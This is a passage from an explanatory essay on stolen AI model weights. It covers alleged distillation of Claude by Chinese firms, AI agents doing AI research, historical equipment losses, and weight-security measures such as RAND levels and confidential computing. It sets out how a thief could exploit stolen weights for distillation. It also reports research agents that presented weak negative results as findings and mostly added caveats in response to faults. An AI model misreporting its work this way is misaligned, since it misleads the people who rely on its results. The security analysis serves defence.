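In June, Anthropic had told the US Senate about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts cannot be added.

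Anthropic says the firms mostly wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against set criteria, so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. Anthropic adds that distillers may ask a model for tens of thousands of different tasks to use in such training. A thief could likewise have the stolen model write tasks and grade attempts at them, even though he can't read the developer's own reinforcement-learning tasks in the weights.

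OpenAI made its own complaint on 12 February in a memo to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new methods to get around OpenAI's defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). It also told the committee that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting a model's reasoning. Computer Weekly quotes its description of a longer process in which they generate artificial data, clean it on a large scale and train their models to prefer better answers. This suggests that good distillation itself takes considerable skill.

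NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese firms' development strategy and says it greatly shortens their development times. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation (Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026)).

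The three firms accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused the Americans of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the agencies on 9 September. It called the allegations groundless, said that American companies also use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

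The charge of a double standard has some merit. Writers and publishers accuse American developers of training on their work without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also repeats a newspaper claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so using it is different from opening fraudulent accounts. The dispute is about whether the firms behaved properly, so it does not show how much they gained.

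The number of exchanges with Claude does not measure how much its answers improved Alibaba's Qwen models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers, which only Alibaba could do. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation explains much of the rapid progress that people take as proof the controls have failed. Just Security puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. It also cites a more cautious view from the Brookings Institution that distillation may partly explain how Chinese models stay so close with much less computing power.

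A stolen model would make distillation easier, however useful distillation is. The holder wouldn't need accounts that the developer could ban, and could see all of the model's reasoning, which Alibaba and Moonshot allegedly worked to extract. The holder could also record the probability of every possible next token, and a new model can learn more from those probabilities than from the chosen token alone. The developer couldn't secretly give the holder worse answers, as the agencies advise companies to do to distillers. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, ten servers generating 17,000 tokens a second each could match that output in about three weeks.

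A thief might also have a better model to learn from. Zhipu reportedly tried to distil Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found it too well defended and went back to the older Opus 4.6. But a stolen copy becomes outdated, while customers get each new model as it comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

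Distillation is also better for catching up than for overtaking. The new model learns to imitate answers the old one could already give, so its builders need something else to make it clearly better.

### The model as a research worker

The holder could also use the model for research. Anthropic says that Alibaba, besides collecting Claude's answers, used Claude to develop training infrastructure and to study model architecture and reinforcement learning. If this is true, a capable rival already thought the model useful for building the next one. The model could help in this way even if it couldn't report how it was trained, because a program that speeds up training is useful wherever the idea came from.

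In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the term comes from an Epoch AI scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at least as a close collaborator in more than 90% of the research, but Anthropic found no area in which it was fully autonomous. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

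These are Anthropic's figures about its own product. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied on a staff survey about AI research. It thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The September figures come from Slack messages and other work records, which avoids some of those problems. But Anthropic still decided how to classify the work, and the share of work that Claude leads does not show how much sooner the next model will be ready.

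Independent researchers got less encouraging results from a harder test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

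The agents did all the engineering without human help, and proposed research directions very similar to the authors' own. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults during dozens of revisions, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

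Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, so the fault is less likely to lie in one model or its software. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

The two sets of evidence are compatible. Anthropic's researchers choose the questions, supervise the work and can stop an agent that is wasting its time, whereas Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves when a result was good enough. Much of AI research is engineering, which the agents could do. A stolen model would therefore be most useful to an organisation that has good researchers but too few engineers. This is another example of Cohen and Levinthal's absorptive capacity, although the model itself might supply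 some of the missing skill. A group that had never trained a large model could get working code from a stolen one, but might not recognise a bad experiment.

The holder would also need a lot of hardware. If each agent used 50 tokens a second, running 30,000 of them would take about 90 of the eight-GPU servers assumed above, and their experiments could require far more servers. Anthropic's agents can presumably use the company's code and the results of earlier experiments, which a thief with only the weights would not have.

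The biggest difference between a stolen model and the B-29 is that the model can write and correct the software for training another model. The bomber could not draw its own parts or help a Soviet factory set up its machines. The model still has no record of what the developer's staff learned over years in the laboratory. The Soviet rocket programme got that kind of knowledge from Gröttrup's team. To get it from an AI company, the model's holder would probably have to hire the company's engineers, as the Shenzhen laboratory hired ASML's.

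## How do owners keep lost hardware or stolen models from being used?

Armed forces and governments have several ways to make lost equipment less useful to an enemy. Crews can destroy equipment before the enemy reaches it. Governments can export a weaker version, build in obstacles to dismantling, or restrict the supply of something else a copier needs. AI developers can use versions of most of these methods, but they cannot get a copied file back.

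### Destroying it in time

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 about 70 miles from Hainan Island. The EP-3 was a propeller aircraft that carried equipment for intercepting radio and radar signals. The fighter broke in half and its pilot died. The EP-3 fell 14,000 feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control and landed at a Chinese air base with 24 people on board. A team from the U.S. Navy and the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, finished a full review of the loss that July. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes the review.

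The crew had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, but one member recalled that they started destroying things only in the last 20. They had no shredder, so they tore up papers by hand. The axe was blunt, so they stamped on laptops and bent them over a chair, but this did not make the data unreadable. They smashed the screens and controls of the interception equipment but left the most important parts, the tuners and signal processors. Only one of them had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. The investigators thought there had been enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the hatch.

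The investigators rated the damage from the lost cipher equipment as low, because its designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually get hold of some. A cipher machine cannot decrypt messages without the right key, a secret setting that users normally change every day. The Americans replaced all the keys within 15 hours except a worldwide GPS key with 250,000 users, which took nearly two weeks to replace.

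The owners of the interception equipment had relied on crews to protect or destroy it, and nobody had designed it to be safe in enemy hands. The investigators rated the damage to tactical signals intelligence as medium, meaning that recovery would take a concerted effort. This worst-case estimate assumed that China would make full use of everything it found. By July the Americans had noticed no resulting change in Chinese communications, but the investigators expected that judging the effect might take years.

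The crew had also carried things they did not need, including nearly a month of future keys and the names of several dozen intelligence staff who were not on board. Leaving these behind would have been easier than destroying them in a damaged aircraft.

### Weaker exports and tamper-resistant parts

A seller can also leave secret features out of the weapons it exports, so that a copier can't recover them. The export version of the Scud-B differed from the nuclear one, and the MiG-21 that Iraq bought was an early day fighter. But a weaker weapon is less useful to the ally who paid for it, and it may still be worth copying, since North Korea found customers for missiles like the export Scud.

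If a government wants to export the better version, it can make the sensitive parts harder to examine. The US Defense Department has required its armed services to consider such "anti-tamper" protection since 1999. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) mentions encrypted software and microchip coatings that are difficult to remove without ruining the chip. The department hoped to delay or discourage reverse engineering but did not expect to prevent it. These techniques mainly deny a copier product knowledge, but they also hinder an enemy who only wants to find the hardware's weaknesses.

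The protection was expensive. One programme estimated that it added $31 million, or 10%, to unit costs. Another needed $56 million, also 10%, and was waiting for the money before it started. A third expected to spend $87 million protecting two technologies, half of it on testing, and thought the work might take five years. It planned to do the work only if it got permission to export the system. A fourth rejected some of its contractor's proposals, which cut the cost from $35 million to $12.5 million, but the work still contributed to a six-month delay.

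Programme managers also struggled to decide what to protect. One listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency reduced to about 50. In another case, two services used the same technology but only one protected it, so an enemy could have learned about it from the other's equipment. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that this could still happen and the department had not fully carried out any of the 2004 recommendations.

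GAO audited the programme's management and cost but did not assess how long the protection would delay a skilled copier. Public evidence on that is poor, and Iran's claims about the RQ-170 drone add little.

### Withholding what the copier needs

A copier who can see every detail of a device may still lack the tools or materials to reproduce it. The Soviet Union had stolen information about quiet submarine propellers but could not machine them accurately enough. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold it suitable milling machines in breach of Western export rules. Export controls work best when there are few suppliers and all of them comply. ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, so the ban on selling them to China has been easier to enforce. But the ban also gave China a strong reason to build its own machines.

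Someone who steals an AI model still needs AI chips to run it. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on 64 or more accelerators. An intelligence agency could probably get 64 chips despite the controls, but it would be much harder to get the tens of thousands needed to serve a million users or train a successor.

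The controls therefore do more to limit how much a thief can do with a model than to stop him from running it. A milling machine for large propellers has few other uses, but chips that run one model can usually run another. A country that already has chips for its own models can use some of them to run a stolen one.

### Five levels of security

An AI developer's best chance is to stop anyone from copying the weights. The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 specialists for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 kinds of attack, from exploiting software faults to bribing staff. The report also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

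| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 |

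RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

It is hard to find out which level any company has reached. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers do not state this publicly and that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. According to Alper, when Khanna wrote to the five American companies in 2026, he also asked what measures they had in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to stopping criminals and insiders, while others had made no public commitment.

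Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced protections against most attackers, but these were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promised that, if its models proved proficient in certain dangerous areas, it would adopt security measures based on RAND's. Outsiders can't judge the developer's present security from this promise, and a thief might take the model before the measures were in place.

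RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turned the third level into 262 specific controls. RAND thought a company could introduce them within six to twelve months, which suggests that it did not regard SL3 as standard practice. A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, wants developers to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

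The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to guard them against theft, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The accompanying code of practice calls for measures proportionate to the likely threats, including independent tests and safeguards against insiders.

### Encrypting a model while it runs

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt a model's weights before it can calculate with them. "Confidential computing" decrypts them only inside a protected part of the hardware. The chip receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software. An intruder who controls the rest of the server or steals its disks gets only encrypted weights.

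Encrypting a model's weights resembles the approach that worked for the EP-3's cipher machines, since a stolen file does little harm while the key is safe. But changing a cipher key protects all later messages, whereas changing the key to a model does not stop a thief who already has the decrypted weights from using them.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, though it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some protection depends on the server's main processor, and manufacturers' security promises exclude physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies have to persuade chip makers well in advance to include them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for dedicated hardware to protect weights where existing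 methods are not enough.

Because model files are so large, developers can also slow their theft by physically limiting how fast data can leave the building. Mistral Large 4's files, at 1.06 terabytes, would take about four months to pass through a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second. That limit would still allow a server to send out 17,000 tokens a second, which takes about 70 kilobytes a second if a token averages four characters. But a site with a thousand such servers would need a limit about a thousand times higher, and the files could then leave in about three hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and interfere with legitimate work.

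### Is it worth the cost?

Strict security slows research. In the Task Force's design, engineers must test and sign any program before it runs near the weights, and each protected area has to fit within one building. Companies would have to move large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. The Task Force wants companies to prepare in advance so they can introduce the full system within six months of deciding they need it, which would postpone some of the slowdown.

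The benefit of preventing theft depends partly on how soon everyone else will have a comparable model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose that a theft would erase a developer's entire four-month lead, and that strict security slows its work by 10%, or about five weeks a year. The security would then help the developer stay ahead only if it prevented at least one theft every three years or so. The 10% is a guess, but the example shows why a company might hesitate to adopt strict security.

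*AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's four-month lag, unless the stolen model is far ahead of anything on the market. A stolen model could be that far ahead, because Epoch compares released models and developers may keep better ones for themselves. Thiergart and colleagues expect that the most valuable use of such models will increasingly be AI research inside the company. An average lag of four months could also include a much larger lag in a dangerous skill such as hacking.

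RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. More than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging governments not to ban such publishing, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use.

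Distillation may also help open-weight models keep up, and protecting the weights does not prevent it. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee recommended penalizing those who do it illicitly. If developers stopped distillation, open-weight models might fall further behind, which would make closed models more worth stealing.

No technical system removes the need to trust people. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed on how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a limit was unnecessary or unworkable. The Task Force doubts that private companies can vet staff well enough against foreign intelligence services without government help. Suppliers are another weakness, and RAND's third security level requires a company to monitor its whole supply chain, including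 the air conditioners.

Employees also know how to train the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and that someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. A company can't lock this knowledge in one building as it can the weights, because engineers take what they remember home and sometimes to jobs with competitors.

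### Getting it back

China released the EP-3's crew after 11 days and agreed to return the aircraft only in pieces. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* records that the two governments disagreed about whether China had any right to inspect it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*, the Chinese had already stripped it of its classified equipment. Getting the aircraft back could not undo what they had learned, but it let American investigators examine what was left and improve their estimate of the damage. China could also no longer fly or study the aircraft. Captors who keep an aircraft still need spare parts for it and eventually wear it out.

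A developer whose model has been stolen still has the original, and recovering the stolen copy would not stop the thief from using the model. He can make many copies in different countries, and nobody could check that he had deleted them all. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The developer can change its passwords and fix the weakness that let the thief in, but neither affects the copies he already has. It can also warn likely victims and use its own copy to look for security holes that the thief might find with his.

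Governments have the same difficulty with published weights. They can order a website to stop offering a model, but people who have already downloaded it still have their copies. *Sovereign by necessity* treats this as an advantage for countries that depend on foreign AI. It advises them to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained models, and enough hardware to run them, in case another government cuts off access.
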